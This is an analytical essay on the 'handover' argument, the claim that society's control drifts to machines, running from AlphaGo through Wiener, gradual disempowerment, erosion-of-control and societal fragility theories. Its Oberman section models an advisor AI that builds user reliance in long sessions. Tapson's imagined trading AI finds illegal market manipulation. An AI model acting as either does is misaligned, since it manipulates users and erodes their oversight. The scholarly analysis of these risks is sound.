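# Are humans gradually ceding control of society to machines? The handover argument since AlphaGo

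## The 2016 match and the two arguments it prompted

The handover argument is that people are gradually giving up control of society to machines through many separate acts of delegation, each reasonable on its own. A hospital buys a program that reads scans, a bank buys one that scores loan applications, and a driver follows the satnav. On this view, control can shift without anyone planning it or any machine wanting it. The usual reply, the co-evolution argument, is that people and their tools have always shaped each other, so growing reliance on machines continues an old pattern and doesn't take away any control that people ever fully had.

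"Handover" is a label for a family of claims, though many of the writers who made them did not use the word. The political theorist David Runciman later used it as a book title. The computer scientist Edward Lee is among those who counter that people never had the control they fear losing. Both arguments existed before March 2016, but they reached a large public that month, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go.

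### Five games in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go has few rules but more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, and strong players rely heavily on a feel for the board that they find hard to put into words. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Go programs still played at amateur level until 2015, and many experts expected them to need another ten years to beat a top player.

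In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Lee was a much stronger player, with 18 international titles, and he predicted he would win by a landslide. Professionals who studied the Fan Hui games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who had worked on the program. Newspapers exaggerated slightly when they called Lee the best player in the world, since at least one ranking put him fifth, as Gleiser (2016) pointed out in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*

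The match ran from 9 to 15 March. AlphaGo won the first three games, which settled the result, then lost the fourth and won the fifth. All five ended in resignation. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, placed the stones for the program.

AlphaGo chose its moves with two neural networks and a search. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. DeepMind trained one network, the policy network, on about 30 million moves from games between strong human players until it could predict which moves an expert would favour. The program then played millions of games against itself and was adjusted to favour the moves that led to wins. The other network, the value network, estimated the chance of winning from any position. During a game, AlphaGo searched a branching tree of moves and replies that is far too large for any computer to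 search in full. The policy network picked out the branches worth following, and the value network evaluated the positions at the end of them. The program selected moves for the highest probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. One of its creators said that the team had supplied the data and the training methods but did not control the moves the program came up with.

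The most famous of those moves was the 37th of the second game, which Lee took unusually long to answer. Fan Hui told Google Arts & Culture that the move broke with all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo could still choose it because, according to Maddison, its search starts from human-like preferences but can override them when it finds that an unlikely move leads to better positions.

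In game four, Lee also played a move that AlphaGo gave a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Professionals named this move, his 78th, "God's Touch", and AlphaGo went on to lose the game. AlphaGo's good moves had surprised its makers, and Maddison told the University of Toronto that the team could not yet say which weakness had caused this defeat, its only loss of the match.

### What commentators made of it

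Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, gathered reactions for the news agency AFP on 12 March, when AlphaGo led 3–0. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that existing methods were more powerful than researchers had thought, which made the question of the long-term outcome more urgent. He called for an entirely new research discipline to keep ever more powerful systems "completely under human control". Russell was talking about future systems, and DeepMind did not lose control of AlphaGo in Seoul. The result supports his argument only because it came early. If Go fell ten years sooner than expected, there may also be less time to prepare for other advances.

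Anders Sandberg, who studied future technology at Oxford, told AFP that the match was not the beginning of the end of humanity, at least if people decide to aim for safe AI and not merely capable AI. He said the AI that changes the world is called automation, and consists of programs that route internet traffic, organise shipments and trade shares. He compared contests like the one in Seoul to the peaks of waves, and said people should be watching the "underlying flood". His view is closer to the handover argument than Russell's worry is, because it places the change in ordinary systems that attract no audience. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason to speak of fear and expected benefits for health and space exploration.

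In *Computer's Go victory reminds us that we need to question our reliance*, Nello Cristianini (2016), an AI researcher at the University of Bristol, noted that most of AlphaGo's learning components were general-purpose tools, similar to those used to analyse images. Similar tools already ran the services through which people pay, shop, read the news and learn. Those services analyse data about their users, infer what they intend and nudge them, mostly towards a click. Cristianini worried that people were putting such systems at the centre of an internet they depend on before anyone understood the consequences for privacy and autonomy. He dismissed killer robots as a present danger. Because the click is a company's goal, users in the case he describes lose some control to the service's operator, through the machine, rather than to the machine itself.

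Jonathan Tapson, writing that month for The Conversation, drew a different lesson from move 37. He argued that a program that learns by playing itself explores strategies no human would try, and that its makers get no insight into the methods it finds. He imagined a stock-trading system built to maximise returns. It would rediscover every known method, including illegal price manipulation, and might find new forms of manipulation that regulators have not identified. Its owner would struggle to forbid a method they could not describe. As a rule of thumb, Tapson proposed that people ask whether they would put a "sociopathic genius" in charge of a process before handing it to an AI. He thought chess and Go might pass this test, but doubted that a Predator drone or the care of a grandmother would.

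His argument shows less about AlphaGo than it seems to, and more about the trader. DeepMind could not predict the program's moves, but it could predict very well that the program would try to win, which was all DeepMind wanted from it. The surprising moves did no harm because the goal of winning left out nothing DeepMind cared about. "Maximise returns" is an incomplete goal because the owner also wants to stay within the law, and a surprising way to raise returns may break it.

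A column in the New Statesman told readers that they were "not even going to notice the takeover" and asked them to look hard at the supermarket's self-service checkout, a static robot that summons a human assistant whenever somebody buys alcohol. The columnist feared that many people would have nothing left to contribute, not that machines would subjugate them, which is a claim more about work and worth than about control. But the checkout is a good example of what the handover argument means by a drift, because nobody thinks of installing one as giving a machine authority over staff.

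In *Machines and minority rule*, the philosopher and writer Tom Chatfield (2016) argued that a Go match invites a "usurpation narrative", in which a creation rises against its creators and replaces them, because games have winners and losers. He rejected that narrative because he thought people are rebuilding the world into something machines can process, not competing with information technology. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The owner of a robot mower adapts the lawn to the machine by laying a wire around it, and the mower then criss-crosses the area inside the wire without any notion of grass.

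Chatfield is often a natural choice to quote against the handover argument, but the rest of his essay contains some of the best support for it. He took a second analogy from Floridi, a couple with one stubborn partner, who stands for software, and one flexible partner. More and more gets done the stubborn partner's way, because otherwise it would not get done. He compared this with what social scientists call minority rule: if five guests in a hundred cannot eat lactose, a cook with one pot makes a lactose-free dinner for everybody. In a world that runs on software, the people who design it are the minority whose rules apply, and by the time a clerk reports that the system won't allow something, it is too late to object. Chatfield therefore denies that machines take control, but not that most people lose some of it.

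Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* offers a simpler reassurance. It argues that whenever someone can specify a task precisely, a specialised device will eventually beat a generalist, as the handaxe beat the hand at digging roots and the hoe beat the handaxe. Divers have reached 331 feet without equipment and 702 feet with fins, weights and inflatable bags, while people in machines have reached the bottom of the sea, and nobody considers the submarine a defeat. The essay concludes that people stay valuable because human intelligence keeps redefining itself and changing the measures of success. Its reassurance depends on this conclusion, but it gives no evidence for it. Losing at any particular task matters little if people go on choosing which tasks are worth doing, but whether they will is the point in dispute.

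Other writers were more hopeful. Cade Metz covered the match for Wired. In a passage quoted by Angela Guess, he wrote that Lee's move in game four was as beautiful as AlphaGo's in game two, and that human genius would grow "in tandem with our creations". Another Wired passage, which appears in The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017), presents move 37 as the moment when machines and humanity began to evolve together. This is the co-evolution argument, but with an oddly late starting date. If the handaxe and the hoe count, co-evolution began long before the match in Seoul, and the more serious versions of the argument depend on that long history. Metz's prediction about human players can at least be checked against the later history of Go.

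### Harari and Kissinger

Two authors with much larger audiences drew wider conclusions. In 2016, around the time of his book *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in the Financial Times, excerpted in Seenthis' *#Dataism*. He wrote that religious myths once made divine authority legitimate, and that humanist ideas later did the same for the authority of human feelings and free will. He blamed "high-tech gurus and Silicon Valley prophets" for a new story that was now legitimizing the authority of algorithms and big data.

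Harari told Nautilus that a person who asks a device what to do can in theory ignore the answer, but that in practice authority shifts to the algorithm. He called the film plot in which robots revolt and humans fight back a comforting myth, because it assumes that machines would rule badly. He feared that machines would make better decisions than people do, and that people would therefore let them decide. In Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’* he gave the example of a rejected job applicant who asks the company why. The company replies that the algorithm said no. When the applicant asks for the algorithm's reason, the company answers that it doesn't know, and that if it could judge applicants well by itself it would not need an algorithm.

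Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, went further in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, which The Atlantic published in June 2018. The article grew out of a talk he had heard about a Go program shortly before AlphaGo's big matches. He wrote that automation deals with means, whereas AI deals with ends because it sets its own objectives. He listed three dangers: that AI would produce results nobody intended, that it would change human thinking and values even when it did what people intended, and that it would reach its goals without being able to explain how. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, read the article as saying that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought is superseding the philosophy it came from.

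Kissinger's distinction between means and ends does not fit his own example, because DeepMind chose AlphaGo's goal of winning at Go. A few paragraphs later, Kissinger himself writes that AI knows only one purpose, to win, and that it is likely to win any game "assigned to it", which implies that someone assigns the game. His second danger remains even if people set the machine's goals. Go players, he observed, used to want more from the game than victory, including lessons for the rest of life. If the strongest player in the world plays only to win, and everyone studies its games, then people may come to do the same without anyone having decided that they should.

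### What it means to be in control

These writers disagree partly because they mean different things by "control". Russell means the ability to restrain a machine, Cristianini means a user's autonomy, and Chatfield means the power of designers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states, any of which would satisfy them.

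The qualifications rule out some cases that might look like control. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, since it happens anyway. A lottery winner was not in control of winning, because nobody can reliably win a fair lottery. The definition concerns whether a person or group can decide what they want and then get it, not whether they have control *over* something else. A teacher can be in control of a class in this sense without physically moving any pupils.

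Chin and colleagues name four conditions, which a thermostat can illustrate. Suppose an office manager wants the rooms to stay within two degrees of 20°C.

1. The manager must be able to set the goal and to set it again when circumstances change. If the dial jams at 20°C, the heating may run perfectly and the manager has still lost something.
2. There must be a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. Then it measures again.
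3. The system must have enough capacity to cope with what the surroundings throw at it. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby named this requisite variety in 1956. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. A powerful heater whose settings never let it run at full strength lacks it as well, because only the capacity that the system actually uses counts.
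4. The goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. If the boiler has a fuel-saving mode that cuts in on the coldest mornings, each component does its job and the office freezes.

Control always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level, so one group can have it while another has lost it. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. No AI governs such a court, but the court can no longer reliably do what it sets out to do. "Handover" is slightly misleading here because it suggests a recipient.

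Some social theorists had already challenged the idea behind this definition by denying that anyone controls a political system or an economy. Chin and colleagues discuss one such work, by Watson and Brezovec, which treats this kind of control as a collapsing fantasy and recommends "attunement", which means watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who shapes conditions and reliably gets the desired result is in control in the sense that matters, however imperfectly. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that people never had any control to lose. A harder problem is that the definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly attainable" and "reliably" to the context. People who shrink their wishes to fit what the software allows, like Chatfield's flexible partner, could easily pass the test. The condition about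 resetting goals helps, because it raises the question of whether they could still want something else and get it.

Chin and colleagues sort goals into strategic, tactical and operational ones. For questions about machines, it is more useful to distinguish three levels of control: making the individual decision, setting the goals and rules, and being able to stop the system or take the decision back. Delegation, in the strict sense, gives up only the first. For example, an office manager who installs a thermostat has delegated the decision of when to fire the boiler but still controls the temperature.

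Engineers and military planners have a related vocabulary for where a person stands while a machine works. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene. A person *out of the loop* does neither. The same heating system can run in all three ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides when to heat | Who sets the temperature | Who can stop it |
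| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop: the device proposes, and the resident presses a button to agree | Resident | Resident | Resident |
| On the loop: the device acts, and the resident watches the display | Device | Resident | Resident |
| Out of the loop: the device runs unattended in a locked box that the landlord has set | Device | Landlord | Landlord |

In the locked-box arrangement, neither the landlord nor the tenant approves or watches anything, so both are out of the loop, yet only the landlord controls the temperature. We therefore can't tell from a person's position in the loop who set the goal, which is often what people are really arguing about.

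A human's presence is also a poor guide to who is in control. Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, but his task was to carry out the program's choices, so he did not decide the moves. Harari's user who always obeys the phone is a harder case, because the user could refuse but never does. That unused power still counts as control if the user would notice a bad answer and could manage without the phone. If the user can do neither, the third level of control is gone, even though the user can still turn the phone off.

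### The premises

With those terms the handover argument can take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. People and organisations let machines make particular decisions because the machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate, and each of these choices is reasonable for whoever makes it.
2. The choices accumulate, and nobody decides on the total.
3. As they accumulate, the people affected lose the ability to set the machines' goals or to take decisions back. Skills fade, institutions reorganise around the machine, and anyone who withdraws falls behind those who do not. *(Evidence could refute this premise.)*
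4. This happens to enough people, in enough of the areas that matter, to affect society as a whole.

Therefore control over society is drifting away from people.

Few people would dispute that reasonable delegation is common and that no one keeps track of the total. The argument depends on whether people who give up individual decisions also tend to lose control of the goals and the ability to switch the system off. Cases of long and heavy delegation would count against it if people changed the goals or took the decision back with tolerable losses, and for it if they tried and could not. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which Kulveit and co-authors put forward in 2025, is largely an attempt to explain why the loss of control would spread beyond individual decisions.

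The co-evolution argument needs three premises.

1. People have always depended on tools, and tools have always changed people's skills, habits and aims.
2. In the past this dependence did not, on the whole, cost people control, and it widened the range of goals they could reach.
3. Today's machines resemble earlier tools in the respects that matter: people set their goals and can stop using them. *(Evidence could refute this premise.)*

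Therefore growing reliance on machines continues the old pattern and is not a loss of control.

Defenders sometimes add that nobody ever fully controlled society. That may well be true, but it gives the conclusion little support, because someone with only partial control can still lose some of it.

Both marked premises concern whether people who delegate still set the goals and can reverse the delegation, so most evidence for one is evidence against the other. The two arguments can still both be right about a single case if they apply to different people. A bank that lets a program make its lending decisions may control its risks better than before, and it can retrain the program or stop using it. An applicant rejected by the program may find nobody at the bank who can explain or reverse the decision.

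## Theories of how control could drift to machines

Someone who delegates a decision to a machine can still, in principle, change its goal or switch it off, so a theory of handover has to explain how people could lose that ability. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), blamed the speed of machines. Later theorists have blamed competition, institutions that no longer need people, and habit.

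### Machines too fast to correct

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can act too fast for people to correct it. He rejected the view, held by many of his contemporaries, that makers can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a fast machine can finish its task long before they understand how it did so, when their criticism is too late to be useful, just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may still hit it. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner.

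Wiener's example of a machine surpassing its maker was a program that played checkers. It analyzed records of earlier games to find which features of a position were associated with winning, and adjusted the weight it gave to each. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its own programmer. Wiener concluded that such programs escape their makers' "completely effective control". That overstates the case, since the programmer, like AlphaGo's makers, still set the goal. His point about speed still holds, because it concerns whether anyone can stop the machine in time.

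To stay in control of a machine, people need to know what it is doing as well as be able to switch it off. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who gets no signals about the position of his limbs, and who falls over as surely as if he were paralysed. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running to make sure beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

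He thought that similar trouble arises when a process runs much more slowly than a human life. A scientist sees only a short stretch of the development of science, so he can judge only in part whether it serves the ends he cares about. The drift that the handover argument describes would be a slow process of this kind, because the total amount delegated would change over decades, even though the machines are fast and each delegation takes only a moment.

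### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how control could drift to machines when giving up oversight benefits those who do it. If it always led to bankruptcy, as with the bottle maker, other owners would take warning, careful owners would outlast careless ones, and there would be no drift. In the paper's account, nobody plans a takeover and no AI has to disobey its owner. The paper argues that people would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work in all three. It builds this hypothesis from six claims.

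The first is that these large systems currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by providing it, and the buyer earns a living too. But markets have also supplied repugnant things, such as human trafficking, and states have seized their citizens' property and revoked their rights.

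The second claim is that people keep these systems serving their interests both explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without their labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit way may well matter more. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states which needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. Culture has a similar limit, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them.

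Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. These states live on oil revenue and similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison is only partial, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army.

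The third claim follows from the second. If an economy or a state needs less human work, people lose both kinds of influence over it. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers, and consumers without wages have little to spend. A government that gets its money from taxing AI companies loses less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do, whereas AI might do both. This contradicts the co-evolution argument's premise that today's machines resemble earlier tools in the ways that matter, but only if AI can eventually do nearly all cognitive work. If people keep some large and valuable class of tasks, they also keep their bargaining power.

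The fourth claim is that these systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI would pursue the rewards more effectively. Recommendation algorithms, for example, have made online content more addictive, and more capable systems could find weaknesses in human psychology faster. Their goal is incomplete, like that of Tapson's imaginary stock trader, but it comes from a market, so no single owner can rewrite it.

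The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems works equally well in either direction. People usually expect systems to contain each other's trouble, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A company that gains from replacing workers with AI can likewise use its profits to lobby for rules that let it replace more of them, and to persuade the public that this is good.

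Remedies can also move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with a basic income. People can buy things again, so businesses have a reason to serve them. But people now depend on the state's payments and the state no longer depends on their taxes, which weakens their position towards the government. Similarly, letting the state protect culture from AI would give officials more power over what people read and say. Giving voters more power over the state would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on culture.

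The last of the six claims is that if the systems drift away from human interests together, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a more extreme version. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing, and rising output hides the change. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food because other uses of these resources pay better. People would then depend, like cattle on an industrial farm, on systems they neither understand nor influence. Because the loss would be global and permanent, it could plausibly end in extinction.

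Much of this depends on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them, and there are obvious exceptions. Retired people in rich democracies don't work, can't strike and won't be conscripted, yet politicians court them, presumably because they vote and younger voters expect to grow old. So explicit influence, such as voting, can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while they live among people whose labour is still in demand. Nobody knows whether votes would be enough if almost nobody's labour were needed. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of implicit influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. That is fair, but it also means there can be no direct evidence that its absence would be disastrous.

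### When delegating pays

Competition starts the drift of control to machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind firms that hand substantial authority to AI, and that states will face the same pressure from rival states.

In this illustration with invented numbers, firms that delegate their decisions to AI grow 20 percent a year, and firms that require a person to sign off grow 5 percent. The delegating firms start with 10 percent of a market with a total size of 100.

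| Year | Size of delegating firms | Size of firms with human sign-off | Delegators' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 62 | 147 | 30% |
| 20 | 383 | 239 | 62% |
| 30 | 2,374 | 389 | 86% |

No firm in this example changes its policy or shrinks. After 20 years, the firms with human sign-off have grown steadily to more than two and a half times their original size, but their share of the market has fallen from nine tenths to less than two fifths. Only the ratio between the two growth rates matters for the shares. The delegators gain about 14 percent on the others each year (1.20 divided by 1.05) and pass half the market in the seventeenth year.

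A rule could remove the growth gap, such as a tax that takes away exactly what delegating adds. Everyone would then grow at 5 percent, and the delegators' share would stay at 10 percent. A rule that removes only part of the gap would slow the shift. If delegators grow at 10 percent, for example, they hold 22 percent after 20 years. If the full rule takes effect only in year 10, their share stays at the 30 percent it has reached by then.

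The rule also leaves the whole market smaller, with a size of 265 after 20 years compared with 622 without it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that restrictions will do much less if only some countries adopt them. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. In the illustration, if one country has the rule and an equally large neighbour does not, delegating firms still hold 46 percent of the two markets combined after 20 years.

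Market share does not by itself amount to control, since a firm that delegates every purchase and price may still set its own goals and be able to take the decisions back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, gives a reason why it might not. It describes an "erosion of control" that can happen without any AI rebelling. In its account, AI systems begin by writing emails, go on to supervise departments, and end up running supply chains too large for any manager to follow. Once they set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and whole industries come to rely on the systems. Switching them off gets more expensive every year, until nobody can afford to. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same in the armed forces, because a force without AI could not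 compete with one that has it.

Dependence supplies a missing step in the handover argument by explaining why individual decisions to delegate become hard to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, but the comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion. Although people depend completely on the grid, governments and companies still decide who gets connected, what electricity costs and which power stations to build. For people to lose more control over AI than they have over the grid, they must also become unable to tell it what to do, or to understand the business well enough to know what to ask for. Hendrycks and colleagues think both will happen, because commerce will move too fast for people to understand. This repeats Wiener's argument and adds an explanation of why nobody slows the machine down.

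### An advisor that can only talk

A person can also come to depend on a single machine. Wiener remarked that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The slave had no authority, and whatever power he had came from his master's willingness to listen. AI safety researchers have worried about a similar problem with "boxing", the proposal to make a powerful AI safe by only letting it answer questions. Such a system, known as an oracle, seems harmless because its user can always ignore it.

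*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) turns this worry into a mathematical model with four main quantities. Its example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
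| ε (influence) | The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1 |
| η (cultivation) | How much a message increases reliance; flattering or engaging messages have a high value |
| δ (decay) | How quickly reliance fades when nothing feeds it |
| γ (patience) | How much the advisor's reward in the next round counts compared with this round |

In each round, the person acts as the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Influence then changes according to this rule:

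ε in the next round = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The first term is the influence that remains after decay. The second is the new influence, which shrinks as ε approaches 1 because the person has less independent behaviour left to change. If every message cultivates reliance at the same rate, influence settles at η/(η + δ). If η and δ are both 0.01, the person ends up following the advice half the time. Without decay, influence climbs towards 1.

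The advisor in the model earns a reward in each round equal to the user's approval. It can *answer*, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or *cultivate*, which builds reliance but is slightly less useful and costs an amount c of approval. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on an advisor question it less and rate it higher, so each unit of influence adds α to the approval in every round. Cultivating is therefore an investment. It costs c now, and it pays a little in each later round. Adding up those later payments, with each round counting less than the one before, shows that the first cultivating message pays for itself only if patience exceeds

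γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Below this threshold, the advisor's best policy is to always answer. Above it, and without decay, the best policy is to cultivate for a number of rounds and then answer forever, relying on the influence it has built up.

Oberman's numerical example has α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01, no decay and a patience of 0.95, which is above the threshold of about 0.909. The first cultivating message lowers the advisor's payoff by 0.1 and raises influence by 0.01, which then adds 0.01 to the payoff in every later round. Suppose the system's memory is wiped between sessions, so each one starts from zero influence. In a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gains from the 14 later rounds total about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds, they total about 0.102. The best advisor therefore cultivates reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. If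 the relationship has no end, it cultivates until the user follows at least 47 percent of its advice. With a patience of 0.99, the figure rises to about 90 percent.

The main result is that the same system with the same rewards can simply help users in short conversations and build up their dependence in long ones. A safety test before launch will miss this if it checks only single answers or the system's influence on the first day. Oberman compares two remedies that act from outside the conversation. A fixed cap on the system's influence limits how much more of their power to reach their own goals users can lose. A memory wipe that comes early enough removes the system's incentive to cultivate dependence. Neither remedy undoes the effects of past advice, so a user who sold a house on bad advice does not get it back.

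In this model, a person can lose power even if their goals stay the same, because Oberman measures power by what the person could be sure of achieving no matter what the advisor said. By this strict standard, even a well-meaning advisor reduces a person's power as reliance grows, although Oberman credits the advisor's help when he adds up the total loss. Harari's user, who always obeys the phone but could in theory refuse, has lost power by this measure as soon as refusing becomes rare.

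The model is simple, as Oberman acknowledges. Its users either follow the advice or ignore it, whereas a real driver might infer from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. It leaves out changes in what people want. It also leaves out the loss of unaided skill, which no cap or memory wipe would prevent. The result depends on Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval. If people came to resent an advisor they couldn't do without, the advisor would no longer gain by cultivating reliance. Reliance in his model also runs in only one direction, while Lo and Zhao have modelled mutual dependence. And because he deals with single relationships, his guarantees do not extend to society, where the people who would have to impose a cap also take advice from AI.

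### A society that becomes fragile

In all these accounts the machines keep working, often very well. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead considers a society that breaks down. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most writers on AI have imagined it as a single event in which a superintelligent system suddenly acts against people, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, starts from harms that researchers usually classify as ethical problems, separate from existential risk and less serious.

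Kasirzadeh combines several such harms into one scenario: manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance and the loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. A society could survive any one of these, but together they wear down its resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to organise in a financial crisis, and the crisis then reduces their trust further. Eventually a modest disturbance sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and the society cannot recover. She compares this gradual decline to a frog sitting in slowly heating water.

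Humans would then lose control without anything else gaining it, as in the courts swamped with fake evidence. The period beforehand would also look different. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a long period of growth and good public services, while Kasirzadeh's view suggests that small shocks would do more and more damage and recoveries would take longer. The weakness of her hypothesis is that it depends entirely on a critical threshold, which she leaves for other work to locate. Without knowing the threshold, a society can see its troubles adding up but cannot tell how close it is to collapse.

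### Would people push back?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that both scenarios, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that reinforces a change. Feedback can also counteract a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because the temperature has risen. Jedlička thinks that societies have many checks of this kind, and that a story in which people slide towards disaster without serious opposition leaves out most of politics.

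He thinks the most neglected brake is that people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which makes even a sound bank fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom may organise against it long before it could do either. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect the development of AI, possibly preventing the takeover people expected.

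Jedlička lists other forces that could slow disempowerment. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI, and he points out that the workers under threat are now often highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also doubts that one kind of disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese government tightly controls both the technology and the public debate about it. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to restore it. But Jedlička admits that attachment to AI could weaken resistance. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds with home robots within days, and he expects some adults to defend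 the AI systems they have grown fond of.

His description of *Gradual Disempowerment* is not quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests, revolutions, regulation, taxes and cultural resistance. They argue that AI would weaken these checks, because a strike needs workers whom the employer cannot replace and a revolution needs soldiers who might refuse to shoot. But he is right that they never estimate how strong the resistance would be or compare it with the pressure it would have to overcome.

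They do answer the question directly when they imagine a reader asking whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. "Not necessarily," they reply, because the pressures on each system affect the others. People might try to use the state and public opinion to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the same state and the same public. This explains why people who notice might fail to stop the change, but it gives little reason to think that they won't notice, apart from the suggestion that prosperity may mask what is happening.

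So the dispute is mainly about whether people would object in time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have the most power to resist now, while economies and armies still need them, and will have the least when the harm is plain to everyone. If people wait until they see the harm, they will probably resist too late, but if they anticipate it, as Jedlička expects, they could resist while strikes and votes still work. In the example of the competing firms, acting early would mean getting a rule in year 1 instead of year 20.

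The history Jedlička cites doesn't prove his case. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, which suggests that a society can fight fiercely over a technology and still adopt it. He also grants that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, that gradual disempowerment might proceed for a long time before any unrest, and that people could still lose control permanently. He doesn't offer a predictive model, but he shows that a smooth loss of control is only one of several possible futures, which counts against treating it as the likely one.

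Reasoning of this kind can show that a drift is possible and what it would require. Delegating has to bring a lasting advantage over competitors, people have to fail to remove that advantage through common rules, and they have to lose their means of forcing a change before they are alarmed enough to use them. Reasoning alone can't show that any of this is happening. Showing that would take data on how much people delegate and on matters such as labour's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these would track who makes individual decisions, and neither side disputes that this is changing. The most useful measure on their list is whether elections and other democratic procedures still change what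 governments do.

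## The historical record of people and their tools

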